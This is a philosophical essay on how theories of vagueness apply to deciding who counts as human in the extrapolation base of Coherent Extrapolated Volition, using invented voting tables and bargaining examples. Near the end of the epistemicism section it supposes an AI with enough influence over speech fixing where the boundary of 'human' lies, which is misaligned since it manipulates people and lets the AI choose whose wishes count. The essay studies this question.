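# Who counts as human when the word is vague: epistemicism, supervaluationism and degree theories applied to the extrapolation base

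## The extrapolation base and why "human" is vague

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about what goal to give an AI far more capable than any person. His essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) suggests that such an AI should act on what humans would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, rather than on its builders' orders or a list of values they wrote in advance. Somebody has to decide whose wishes the AI should work from, and Yudkowsky's answer is, roughly, those of every human now alive. But "human" is a vague word. The vagueness rarely matters now, because nearly everything on Earth is either plainly human or plainly not. It would start to matter if people changed their bodies and brains, by small steps, into something else.

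### What the AI would work out

Yudkowsky explains the central idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who gives him box A has done as he asked but has not helped him. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is the choice he would make if he knew where the diamond was. To extrapolate a volition is to predict how a person would choose after improvements such as knowing more.

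The simplest improvement the extrapolation makes to people is to give them more knowledge, and another is to give them more time and ability to think. It also takes account of the person someone wishes to be. Suppose Fred hates Steve and plans to kill him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would later look back on the plan with horror. Killing Steve is then not part of Fred's volition. Because people form their views with other people, the AI has to predict how they would develop together, which Yudkowsky thinks is no more intractable than predicting each of them alone.

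The AI would then act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, with some allowance for how strongly they hold them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives an example. Nearly everyone, once extrapolated, would want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop people from being turned into paperclips and not intervene over toppings.

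Yudkowsky takes this indirect approach because the builders may be wrong about what is good. Ancient Greeks who wrote their own values into a superintelligence would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and there is no guarantee that present-day programmers would do better. He also thinks programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. His procedure is therefore only a starting point for finding out what procedure humanity would prefer, and it can then rewrite itself. He admits that the programmers remain responsible, since different starting points might lead to different final arrangements.

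That starting point includes the list of beings whose wishes are extrapolated. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret adopts Seth Baum's argument that designers cannot leave certain matters for the AI to figure out, including "standing", the question of whose views count at all. The AI can't settle this by consulting people, because it would first need to know whom to consult.

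### The stated base and the reasons for it

The usual name for this list, the extrapolation base, comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2004 Yudkowsky included "humanity's billions as they exist today" and let the majority of extrapolated humans decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees later. The Arbital text keeps the same base, all existing humans, and defends it against several alternatives.

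There are three arguments against including all mammals in the extrapolation base. First, the builders could be wrong that mammals deserve a say. If they are right, extrapolated humans would reach the same view and act on it anyway, but if they are wrong, including mammals from the start makes the mistake permanent. Second, extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as a world in which they rule over other, suffering animals. The third argument concerns fairness between people. Someone who wants animals protected can use their share of influence to protect them, and the programmers have no particular reason to favor that person's cause over everyone else's.

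Arbital relies mainly on fairness, for good reason. The worries about mistakes and dreadful wishes would equally justify a base containing only the builders, who could say that they might be wrong to include everyone and that strangers might want terrible things. The obstacle to a builders-only base is political, because other people can support the project, tolerate it, or get angry at a small group that takes over the world. On this view, "everyone alive gets a vote" is a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Other mammals don't support or object to the project, so this political reason for inclusion doesn't apply to them.

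The extrapolation base does not extend to all sapient beings in the universe, for similar reasons. Many of them might have wishes as alien to us as those of a parasitic wasp, humans can add them later, and they are not here to object. The dead are harder to exclude, because some of them contributed to the project's ideas and their wishes would hardly be alien. Arbital falls back on the simplicity of including only the living, and on the fact that dead people such as the physicist Leo Szilard cannot object.

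The text then includes very young children, uncontacted tribes, and any cryonics patients whom medicine could revive. None of them can protest either, so the inability to object cannot by itself be the reason for excluding the dead and the mammals. Arbital gives other reasons for including the powerless: ignoring living people is worse than ignoring dead ones, they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

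These are reasons of decency and convenience more than of principle, and critics have objected to them on that point. Moret compares the standard base with one containing only men, or only the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI. Those left out of such a base would have to hope that the people in it cared enough about them, and Moret thinks non-human animals and future digital minds are in the same position under CEV. He would take the interests of all sentient beings into account directly. A commenter on the Arbital page instead disputes the claim that the standard base is a Schelling point. One could weight people equally, or by their present influence, or count everyone who has ever lived, or the future generations that would have existed, or every creature whose wishes an AI can extrapolate. The commenter thinks people would not converge on any of these without argument.

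The base has changed little in twenty years. A 2023 addition to Arbital's text, signed with Yudkowsky's initials, concerns bargaining between the members and does not change who they are. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a short summary last edited in April 2026, still refers simply to "humanity".

### Borderline cases and the sorites argument

A word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him again or thinking harder about what "tall" means won't settle the question. This differs from an ordinary gap in knowledge, such as when identical twins stumped detectives until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. The detectives' question had an answer, but they lacked a method for finding it. No method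 seems to be missing in the case of the 1.8-metre man.

Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. "Child" is ambiguous between "offspring" and "young person", and a speaker can clear this up by saying which sense he meant. But the sense "young person" itself has borderline cases, and he cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it.

Vague words give rise to the sorites argument, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. The encyclopedia's version goes like this:

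1. A one-day-old human being is a child.
2. If a human being is a child at *n* days old, that human being is still a child at *n* + 1 days old.
3. Therefore a human being 36,500 days old is a child.

The argument concludes that hundred-year-olds are children, which is false. Its starting point is plainly true and its reasoning is ordinary mathematical induction, so the error should lie in the claim that anyone who is a child one day is still a child the next. But in standard logic, denying that claim means accepting that there is a number *n* such that a person is a child at *n* days old and not a child the day after. Hardly anyone believes there is such a day. The paradox is that the claim about single days and the falsehood of the conclusion both look undeniable.

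### From an unmodified person to a mind on hardware

The same argument works for "human". Take a woman called Mara and suppose that she changes in the following way.

1. Mara has an ordinary human body and brain.
2. She gets an implant that restores her hearing.
3. She adds an implant that stores and recalls memories, and comes to depend on it.
4. Doctors alter a few genes in her body to remove the risk of a disease.
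5. They go on altering genes until her genome lies well outside the range of any unmodified person.
6. They exchange one in a hundred of her neurons for artificial parts, each of which sends the same signals as the cell it replaces.
7. Half of her neurons are artificial.
8. All of her neurons are artificial, though the rest of her body is living tissue.
9. Machine parts take the place of the rest of her body, organ by organ.
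10. Her mind runs as a program on a computer, and she has no body.

Medicine has counterparts to stages 2 and 4. The later stages are speculation, and nobody knows whether a mind could survive them. The ten stages can be divided into as many smaller steps as one likes, most easily between 5 and 8, where neurons can be replaced one at a time. Mara with no artificial neurons is human. If she is human with *n* artificial neurons, then surely she is human with *n* + 1, since a single cell among tens of billions cannot make the difference. So she is human with all of them artificial. The same reasoning, applied to the cells of her body, leads to the conclusion that she is human at stage 10, when she is a program.

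The argument also runs in the other direction. A program on a computer is not a human being, and giving it one living cell does not make it one. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that Mara was not human at stage 1. The two arguments have the same form but opposite conclusions, so at least one contains a mistake, and it is hard to see why only one would.

For CEV, suppose that on the day the AI starts work there are people who stopped at every stage of modification. The AI's builders need a list of who is in the extrapolation base, and each of these people is either on it or not (or partly on it, which is one of the options the theories of vagueness raise). If the AI started today, there would be nobody at the intermediate stages, and the unclear cases would be others, such as embryos. So the difficulty depends on modification coming before the AI or along with it, which is a substantive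 assumption but not a strange one for a world close to building a superintelligence.

Arbital's reasons for its base conflict when applied to someone at stage 7. She can protest. She may have paid for the project or worked on it. She'll be present in the future, her relatives would be furious at her exclusion, and her wishes grew out of ordinary human ones, so they probably don't resemble a wasp's. These reasons favor including her. The advice to start narrow and let the extrapolated majority widen the membership later counts against it. The appeal to a simple boundary doesn't help, because people can rally around "everyone alive" without negotiating only if they can tell who it covers, and they can't when there is someone at every point in the row.

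### How much, and of what

The argument about childhood has an obviously false conclusion. The argument about Mara may not, since some readers will think that she is still human at stage 10. They may have a different view of what determines whether the word "human" applies, rather than a more generous view of how much replacement a human can survive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction. How many grains make a heap is a question of amount, but counting can't settle whether a two-headed man who loses one head has been decapitated. The doubt is whether "decapitate" means removing a head or leaving a body headless. For normal bodies the two coincide, so nobody had to choose. John Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories has the same structure. If being the same person depends on memories, the prince is now in the cobbler's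 bed, and if it depends on the body, he is still in his own. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that past usage fits both answers and that nothing else decides between them.

"Human" goes by several things that have always come together, among them descent from human parents, a living body of a certain kind, and a mind of a certain kind. In Mara's row they come apart:

- If descent is what matters, she is human at every stage, because nothing that surgeons do to her changes who her parents were. There is no borderline zone in the row at all.
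- If the living body matters, she stops being human somewhere between stages 5 and 10, and it is unclear where.
- If the mind matters, it depends on what the replacements do to her thinking. Perfect substitutes would leave her human to the end. Substitutes that slowly changed her interests and feelings would produce a borderline zone of their own.

So the row contains vagueness of degree (how much replacement is too much) and also vagueness over which features matter. Measuring her tissue more exactly is relevant to the first kind but doesn't help with the second, which can also arise without any gradual change. Suppose scientists build a child from synthetic cells, with an entirely normal body and mind and no parents. The child is human by body and mind but not, or not clearly, by descent. A theory that handles heaps well may have less to offer on the second kind of vagueness, so it is fair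 to ask which of the two problems each theory has solved.

### Human beings and persons

"Human" is also ambiguous. In "On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion" (1973), the philosopher Mary Anne Warren distinguished its genetic sense, which covers any member of the species, from its moral sense, which covers full members of the moral community. An argument that killing innocent humans is wrong (moral sense) and that a fetus is human (genetic sense) switches senses between its premises. Warren used "person" for the moral sense and named five traits that bear on it: consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, the capacity to communicate, and a concept of oneself. She did not require all five, but she held that a being with none of them is certainly not a person.

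The two words apply differently across Mara's row. At stage 10 she may have all of Warren's traits but no human cells. The CEV literature does not always distinguish these senses. Yudkowsky worries that a too literal extrapolation could divert infants from *becoming* humans. Infants are already human in the genetic sense, so he must mean something closer to a grown human mind.

Writing "person" into the base instead would change who gets in, but it wouldn't remove the vagueness. A newborn has few of Warren's traits and could drop out, contrary to Arbital's stated intent, while an intelligent alien would qualify. The vagueness would remain because reasoning and self-awareness come in degrees, and a being can have some of the five traits and lack others. Moret's preferred word, "sentient", probably has borderline cases too, perhaps among insects or simple programs. The examples from here on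 use "human" in the biological sense, because that is the word in the stated base.

### The main theories

Philosophers have three main accounts of the middle of such a row. Epistemicism holds that there is a sharp cut-off, so that replacing one particular neuron takes Mara from human to not human, and that we cannot know which neuron it is. Supervaluationism holds that the meaning of "human" allows many sharp boundaries. On this view, a statement is true if it is true on all of them, and "Mara is human" is neither true nor false when they disagree. Degree theories hold that truth comes in amounts between 0 and 1, so that "Mara is human" becomes a little less true with each replacement. Contextualism, the best known of the other accounts, holds that the boundary of a vague word shifts with the occasion of use.

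## How an unclear member can change the result

Doubt about whether someone like Mara is human matters for CEV only if counting her could change what the AI does. That depends partly on what the builders ask the procedure to produce.

### What the procedure has to produce

A CEV procedure may have to produce up to three kinds of output:

- a yes or no on each being, so that Mara is either in the extrapolation base or out of it
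- a weight for each being, so that Mara's wishes might count half as much as an unmodified person's
- a final choice about what the AI does

Only the AI's final choice must always be definite, because the AI has to either act or do nothing. If it would make the same choice whether or not Mara is in the base, nobody has to decide whether she belongs there. Weights can also replace a yes-or-no answer, and they already appear in the CEV literature. Arbital describes a safety check in which the project's contributors approve or reject the result, with each person's say weighted by their contribution.

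The final choice may also be to wait. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI not to guess when people's wishes are too disorderly to extrapolate. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown. In the safety check on Arbital, if the contributors reject the result, the AI tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. Waiting has drawbacks too, since events continue in the meantime and Yudkowsky expected many careless AI projects.

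### How the 2004 proposal combines wishes

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with no strong disagreement against it. He describes three things that can weaken a wish:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. The AI may be able to say only that someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not.
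- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

Coherence goes up as more people share a wish, and as they hold it more strongly or on more settled grounds. It goes down as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

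The proposal also requires much less agreement to rule out a specific future than to steer humanity into one. Spread, muddle and distance weaken support for a future faster than opposition to it. Yudkowsky's example is a prediction, 80% likely to be right, that our distant descendants will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

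He gave no formula for any of this, and within two days he had partly changed his mind. He thought a strong enough win should be able to rewrite the whole procedure, because humanity might never get far from the programmers' first attempt if every change to the rules needed broad agreement. So he moved the rules about coherence out of the starting procedure, except where they would do no harm. Elsewhere in the same essay he writes of a majority vote among extrapolated people. He therefore left no settled rule to calculate with.

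### An invented example

The example below is invented. It simplifies CEV to majority rule so that anyone can check exactly where the boundary of "human" starts to affect the result.

Suppose the base has 1,000 clear members, and the AI has to choose between two arrangements for the future, X and Y, neither of which leaves things as they are. After extrapolation, 521 of the clear members want X and 479 want Y. There are also 100 modified people, all borderline beings, in five groups of 20 numbered from 1 (least modified) to 5 (most modified). All 100 want Y.

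If the people within a group are alike, and if one group counting as human means that every less modified group does too, there are six places to put the cut-off.

| Groups that count as human | Modified people counted | Votes for X | Votes for Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 521 | 479 | X by 42 |
| Group 1 | 20 | 521 | 499 | X by 22 |
| Groups 1–2 | 40 | 521 | 519 | X by 2 |
| Groups 1–3 | 60 | 521 | 539 | Y by 18 |
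| Groups 1–4 | 80 | 521 | 559 | Y by 38 |
| Groups 1–5 | 100 | 521 | 579 | Y by 58 |

X wins if at most two groups count, and Y wins if three or more do. Each person's wishes, body and brain are the same in every row. An engineer who set the cut-off after group 2 because the software needed a value would have chosen X for everyone. If the winning side could then rewrite the procedure, as Yudkowsky suggested a strong winner should, the cut-off might affect much more than this one question.

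Yudkowsky's rule about not guessing would not catch the problem. It applies to spread and muddle in people's wishes, but every wish in this example is predictable and consistent. The doubt is about whose wishes to count. An AI given any one of the six lists would get a clear answer and have no reason to call a programmer, unless its builders had also told it to compare the lists.

### When the boundary cannot matter

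On a second question, whether to do Z, the clear members split 700 in favor and 300 against. Even if all 100 modified people oppose Z, it wins by 700 to 400. No cut-off changes the result, so the AI can act without anyone deciding who is human.

Let *a* be the number of clear members on the larger side, *b* the number on the smaller side, and *k* the number of borderline beings. In the worst case for the larger side, all *k* borderline beings get a vote and join the smaller side. With one vote per member, the vote is then *a* against *b* + *k*, so the boundary cannot change the result if *a* − *b* is greater than *k*. With 100 borderline beings, Z's margin of 400 meets this condition, but X's margin of 42 does not.

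With a smaller margin, the result may still not depend on the cut-off. If the modified people had all wanted X, for example, X would have won at every cut-off. The condition also covers fractional weights, because a being with less than a full vote can move the margin by less than one. The condition is not hard to meet at the scale of the real world. Among eight billion clear members, a lead of one percentage point is 80 million votes, so a few thousand borderline people could change the result only if the vote was almost tied.

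However, the condition takes the clear members' wishes as fixed, while CEV extrapolates people as if they had "grown up farther together". If the modified people are included in that extrapolation, they may persuade some of the clear members, and the 700 could become 600 or 750. The builders could deal with this by having the AI model the clear members as living among modified people, as they really would, whether or not it counts the modified people's own wishes. The figures for the clear members would then be the same at every cut-off.

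Comparing headcounts isn't enough, because CEV gives more influence to strongly held wishes. If the modified people cared more than four times as much about Z as the average clear member did, their 100 votes would outweigh the margin of 400. Without some limit on how much a strong wish can count, unclear members could overturn any margin.

### Asking for more than a majority

CEV would probably not act on a split of 521 to 479, since the AI is supposed to leave alone matters on which people's wishes don't cohere. But if CEV requires wider agreement, the boundary of who counts as human can still change the result on questions where agreement is close to the required level.

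Suppose the AI acts only when at least two-thirds of the members agree. Neither X nor Y gets above 53% at any cut-off, so the AI does neither, and the boundary no longer affects that choice. But it now affects whether the AI does Z. If all the modified people oppose Z, its support is 70% when none of them count, 67.3% when two groups count and 66.0% when three groups count. The AI does Z at the three narrowest cut-offs and refrains at the three widest. Any fixed threshold will make the boundary matter for questions where support is close to that threshold.

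### Bargaining and hostile minorities

One way to avoid thresholds is to let people bargain. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed an imaginary parliament for a person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is, and the delegates trade support and then vote. Someone who gives 10% to utilitarianism and 90% to egoism would live mostly for themselves, but might donate some income to research on existential risk because the utilitarian delegates care so much about it. Arbital borrows this model for CEV, with delegates who represent people instead of theories.

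Bostrom wanted to stop any group with 51% of the delegates from having absolute power, so he has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. In fact, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) prefer to hold an actual lottery, and they also value the protection it gives minorities.

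This makes the effect of the boundary more gradual. If everyone votes for their favorite, the chance of X is 52.1% when no modified people count and 47.4% when all of them do, and it falls by about one percentage point with each group. Moving the cut-off by one group therefore barely alters anyone's bargaining position. (In Bostrom's version the final count can still tip from X to Y.)

But bargaining of this kind has a serious flaw, which Thomas Cederborg pointed out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). Each delegate compares a proposed deal with what would happen without one, which under Bostrom's device is like picking one member at random and letting that person decide everything (the random-dictator baseline). Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who sincerely want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. The other delegates have to treat that outcome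 as a real possibility. To rule it out, they agree to vote for a lesser punishment of themselves, which the fanatics will accept in return for near certainty. The lesser punishment can be horrific if a clever AI could think of something far worse.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital and gave a simple numerical example. Suppose 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and Heaven scores 1, nothing at all scores 0 and Hell scores −100. Even if the other 99% would all choose Heaven for everybody, an ordinary person's expected score without a deal is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. That is worse than nothing, so the 99% would do better to accept a deal that gave the hostile 1% the entire future. Yudkowsky concluded that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random-dictator baseline.

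The same arithmetic shows how much the margin condition depends on majority rule. If the 1,000 clear members are unanimous, adding one hostile borderline being cannot change the result under majority rule, because the margin is 1,000 to 1. Under random-dictator bargaining, however, the clear members' prospects without a deal fall below zero if the being's preferred outcome is more than 1,000 times as bad for them as their own is good. In that case, whether the being belongs in the base could determine the result.

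A commenter on Cederborg's post argued that the problem is unlikely to arise in practice. True fanatics are rare, they said, and people who call for eternal torture are confused and would change their minds on reflection. Minds designed for welfare might also be capable of happiness about as intense as their worst suffering. The first reason is weak, because a small group can still have a large effect if its threat is bad enough. We don't know whether reflection would change every fanatic's mind. The point about intensity is stronger. If Hell were only as bad as Heaven is good, the hostile group would have to be half the population to push the others' prospects down to zero. Cederborg replied that the procedure gives extra influence to whoever is most determined to hurt others, whatever population the AI starts from.

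Cederborg notes that simply dropping the baseline would let any solid majority, however narrow, do anything it liked to everyone else, and the cut-off in the X and Y example would again decide which side had the majority. He suggests keeping the bargaining but filtering the wishes that go into it. The AI would count a wish about a particular person only if the wish shows concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. This removes the fanatics' threat, at least on any ordinary reading of "well-being".

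The filter protects only the individuals whose wishes the AI works from, so someone has to specify who they are. If the cut-off falls after group 2, the people in groups 3, 4 and 5 lose both their votes and their say over which wishes about them the AI considers. If some clear members wanted to reverse other people's modifications by force, the filter would block that wish where it concerned group 2 but allow it where it concerned group 3.

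## Epistemicism: a sharp boundary that cannot be known

Epistemicists think that one of the six cut-offs in the voting example is correct and that nobody can find out which. On this view, vagueness is a kind of ignorance. The view's best-known defenders are Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), and Roy Sorensen, in *Vagueness and Contradiction* (2001). They explain the ignorance differently, which affects what a very capable AI could know about its own extrapolation base.

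### The last human in the row

Epistemicists apply classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, to vague words without exception. "Mara is human" is therefore either true or false at every point as surgeons replace her cells one by one. If she is human at the start and not human once no living cell remains, then at some point replacing one more cell makes her no longer human. So the premise that a single cell never makes a difference is false. It fails for only one cell out of billions, which may be why it looks convincing.

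Wright (1995), a critic of epistemicism, describes the view in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*. When a case is unclear, people hesitate, disagree without end, or agree that any definite answer would be out of place. Epistemicists think these reactions only mean that people don't know where the boundary is, whereas we usually take them to mean that there is no fact to know.

The main argument for a last human is that denying it means giving up some classical logic, which intuitionists are willing to do. They agree that the one-cell premise leads to absurdity, but they refuse to infer that it fails at a particular cell, because nobody could identify that cell. Wright (2021), in *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox*, credits epistemicists with one insight, that vagueness lies in how people judge and not in gaps in what their words mean. Intuitionism avoids positing a hidden cell, but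 it leaves the builders of an AI with no correct list of humans to aim at.

Epistemicists can say the same about which features make someone human. Either descent from human parents is enough or it isn't, and the way people use the word has settled which, even if nobody can tell how. If descent is enough, Mara's row contains no line between human and non-human.

### Why nobody can find the line

Wright illustrates the epistemicist's picture with 100 soldiers standing in order of height, from 6 feet 6 inches down to 5 feet 6 inches. An observer has to judge by eye which of them are at least 5 feet 10 inches tall. There is a first soldier below that height. But if the heights decrease evenly, each man is only about an eighth of an inch shorter than the one before, so an observer who picks the right soldier has made a lucky guess.

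Williamson's explanation of vagueness starts from cases like this. He thinks that knowledge gained by an inexact method needs a margin for error, meaning that a person knows something only if it would still be true in cases they couldn't tell apart from the actual one. A tape measure would remove the difficulty with the soldiers. The difficulty with Mara is that people know the meaning of "human" only inexactly, even if everyone knows exactly how many of her neurons are artificial.

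If the line falls at 30 billion artificial neurons, Mara is human with 30 billion and not human with one more.

1. An observer who knows the exact count believes that Mara is human at 30 billion. The belief is true.
2. People might easily have used "human" very slightly differently, so that the word stopped applying one neuron earlier.
3. The observer would not have noticed the difference, and would still have said "Mara is human" at 30 billion. The sentence would then have been false.
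4. So the observer could easily have been wrong, and is right only by luck.
5. A belief that is right only by luck is not knowledge. (Philosophers call a belief "safe" if it could not easily have been false, and many of them think that knowledge has to be safe.)
6. Therefore the observer does not know that Mara is human at 30 billion.

The same reasoning applies to counts just below 30 billion and to those just above it, where she is not human. To know where the line is, someone would have to know the facts on both sides of it, and nobody does. People can still know that Mara is human with ten artificial neurons, because no small change in usage would have excluded her. For some range of counts, nobody can know whether she is human, and nobody can know exactly where that range begins or ends.

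The weak point is step 5. This kind of argument explains our ignorance only if a belief must be safe even against changes in what its words mean to count as knowledge. In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns describe a series of cases in which, they argue, someone's belief fails this test but is still knowledge. They also argue that the condition, even if correct, would not show that cut-offs are unknowable. If they are right, there might still be a line that we don't know, but epistemicists would need another explanation of why we don't know it.

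### How usage could fix a line

Step 2 of the argument also needs defending. Williamson thinks that a community's use of a word, together with its surroundings, fixes what the word means. Where the line goes depends on what very many people say, so no single speaker decides it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares this to long-range weather, where a butterfly in Tokyo might set off a tornado in Kansas.

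Philosophers call this sensitivity semantic plasticity. Tiny shifts in usage would move the line without speakers noticing. *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes* (Domosławski 2022) supports this idea by pointing out that large changes in usage clearly change what a word means, and that any large change consists of many small ones. This shows only that some of the small changes matter. Still, if the line lay close to the people in group 3 of the voting example, a slight change in how people talked before the AI started work could switch its choice between X and Y.

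Some words may be less sensitive to small changes in usage. Tom Dougherty's *Vague Value* gives the example of "orangutan". If our use of the word comes close to picking out one natural kind, the word refers to that kind, and would still do so if we used it slightly differently. Hawthorne's *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022) points out that on Williamson's theory such a word isn't vague. We might be unable to tell whether some animal is an orangutan, but this would be ordinary ignorance, like not knowing the length of a rod to the nearest nanometer.

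"Human" in the biological sense could be a word like that. Dougherty also considers that several overlapping kinds may be equally natural. This seems more likely for Mara, since nothing in nature separates people with 30 billion artificial neurons from people with one more. Hawthorne finds it tempting to think that "conscious", in the sense of having experiences, does pick out a single property. Moret proposes putting all sentient beings in the base. If Hawthorne is right, we might be unable to discover whether an insect belongs there, even though the question isn't vague.

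### Would an AI that knew all the usage know the line?

The argument for our ignorance relies on people not noticing small shifts in meaning. An AI with a complete record of how everyone uses "human" would notice shifts in usage that we miss. Williamson accepts that a case that is borderline for us need not be borderline for beings with much greater powers of thought, and he does not claim that nobody could ever know where the line is.

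But a complete record of usage would not be enough to settle a moral question. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, imagines a couple agonizing over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. A linguistic anthropologist brings them data on how their community uses the word "permissible", and after working through it they conclude that the abortion is permissible. Schoenfield thinks this is the wrong way to decide, but that epistemicists have to allow it.

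Hawthorne replies that epistemicists don't have to allow it, because Williamson denies that there is any method for calculating meaning from use. Counting how often people say yes and no does not give the conditions under which a sentence is true. According to Hawthorne, a "superbeing" that knew the answer would need to know the relevant facts about usage and the environment, perhaps down to microscopic detail, and the rule that leads from those facts to meanings.

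It is hard to see how an AI could learn that rule. People can give it only clear cases as examples, and many rules that agree on those cases differ on Mara. Even if the AI settled on the right rule, it could easily have settled on another, so its belief would be a lucky guess like ours. An AI that knew both the usage and the rule would escape the argument, but this assumes the knowledge in question. Hawthorne suggests that we could take a superbeing's word for it if it impressed us on questions we can check. But we can check its answers only on clear cases, and success there is weak evidence that it knows the answer in unclear ones.

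Sorensen's version of epistemicism rules out even this route. He thinks that when a borderline statement is true, it has no truth-maker, meaning that nothing in the world makes it true. "Mara is human" could be true at 30 billion neurons even though no fact about her or about English makes it so. In that case, no amount of information would show the AI where the line is. This view keeps the hidden line but makes it even harder to see why anyone should care where it falls.

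Williamson also argues from imagined speakers who know everything relevant. Someone removes grains from a heap one at a time and, after each removal, asks every speaker whether a heap remains. They all start by saying yes, and each stops at some point. If they all stop at the same grain, there seems to be a line there. If they stop at different grains, the word must leave them some discretion. Williamson then instructs them to use that discretion as cautiously as possible, saying yes only where the word's meaning requires it. If one speaker now goes on longer than another, at least one of them has not followed the instruction, so they should all stop at the same grain.

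The two possibilities have different consequences for CEV. Suppose several all-knowing AIs go through the five groups of modified people and say who is human. If they all stop after group 2, the builders have their list and X wins. If some stop after group 2 and others after group 3, the choice between X and Y depends on which AI the builders asked. Asking the AIs to be cautious would make them agree, but on a different question, namely who the word *has to* cover. A critic can also deny that they would agree, because it may be unsettled who the word has to cover, and then it is unsettled which of the AIs obeyed. So the argument shows that a line somewhere is hard to avoid, but not that the line is the boundary of "human".

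An all-knowing speaker might also decline to answer. In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, Cian Dorr describes someone who can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full. A person who can't see it asks her whether it is "pretty full". She expects either "yes" or "no" to mislead the questioner about how much is in the glass, so she can decline to give either answer without being ignorant of anything. An AI that refused to say whether Mara was human might be in the same position, so its builders could not conclude that it was withholding the location of the line.

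A capable AI could also affect the usage it was studying. Domosławski discusses a puzzle by Adam Sennet about Barney, who knows every use of the word "rich" and how usage fixes its meaning. Barney wants the cut-off to stay at $40,000, so whenever someone's remark would move it, he arranges for another that moves it back. The word still seems vague to everyone else, but its meaning no longer shifts. Domosławski suggests that epistemicists could say the word has stopped being vague without its speakers realizing. If Barney announced what he was doing, other people could learn the cut-off from him.

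An AI with enough influence over what people say could do the same with "human". People could then know exactly who was in the extrapolation base, but only because the AI had decided which line to protect.

### Acting without knowing the line

Even if nobody can know where the line is, the builders may think some locations more likely than others. Suppose five groups are numbered from least to most modified, and the builders' credences that each is human are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If a group is human only when every less modified group is, the probability that the line falls between two neighboring groups is the difference between the credences for those groups. For example, the probability that it falls between groups 2 and 3 is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

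| Groups that count as human | Probability | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | X by 42 |
| Group 1 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | X by 22 |
| Groups 1–2 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | X by 2 |
| Groups 1–3 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | Y by 18 |
| Groups 1–4 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | Y by 38 |
| Groups 1–5 | 0.2 | Y by 58 |

One sensible aim is to do what the true base would choose. X wins at the three narrowest cut-offs, which have a combined probability of 0.6, so builders with this aim should choose X.

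Another sensible aim is to give as many humans as possible what they want. X has 521 votes wherever the line falls. Y has 479 votes from clear members, plus 20 from each group that turns out to be human. Its expected number of votes is 479 + 20 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 531, so builders with this aim should choose Y.

The two aims conflict because the probability of winning doesn't account for the size of the win. X's most likely victory is by only 2 votes, while Y wins by 18 or more whenever it wins. On average, the builders will fall 17.2 votes short of the better option if they choose X (0.1 × 18 + 0.1 × 38 + 0.2 × 58) and 7.2 votes short if they choose Y (0.1 × 42 + 0.1 × 22 + 0.4 × 2).

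Different evidence also matters for each aim. For builders who want to match the true base, only group 3 matters, because X wins exactly when group 3 is not human. Becoming certain that groups 4 and 5 aren't human would not change the probability of 0.6. For builders who count expected votes, all five credences matter equally. The same discovery would take 10 votes from Y's expected total and leave X and Y tied at 521.

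Neither aim is clearly right for CEV. If the base has the authority to decide, as an electorate does, the builders should try to do what it would decide, however close the vote. But coherence, as Yudkowsky describes it, depends on how many people share a wish and how strongly they hold it, so a difference of 2 votes should matter less than a difference of 58.

Counting expected votes has a serious weakness, though, because a large enough group could control the result on a very small chance of being human. Suppose the people in group 5 are programs who can copy themselves, and there are 2,000 of them instead of 20. The builders are still 80% sure that none of them is human, but Y's expected number of votes is now 927, while X's is still 521. Builders who try to match the true base avoid this problem, since they would still choose X with a probability of 0.6.

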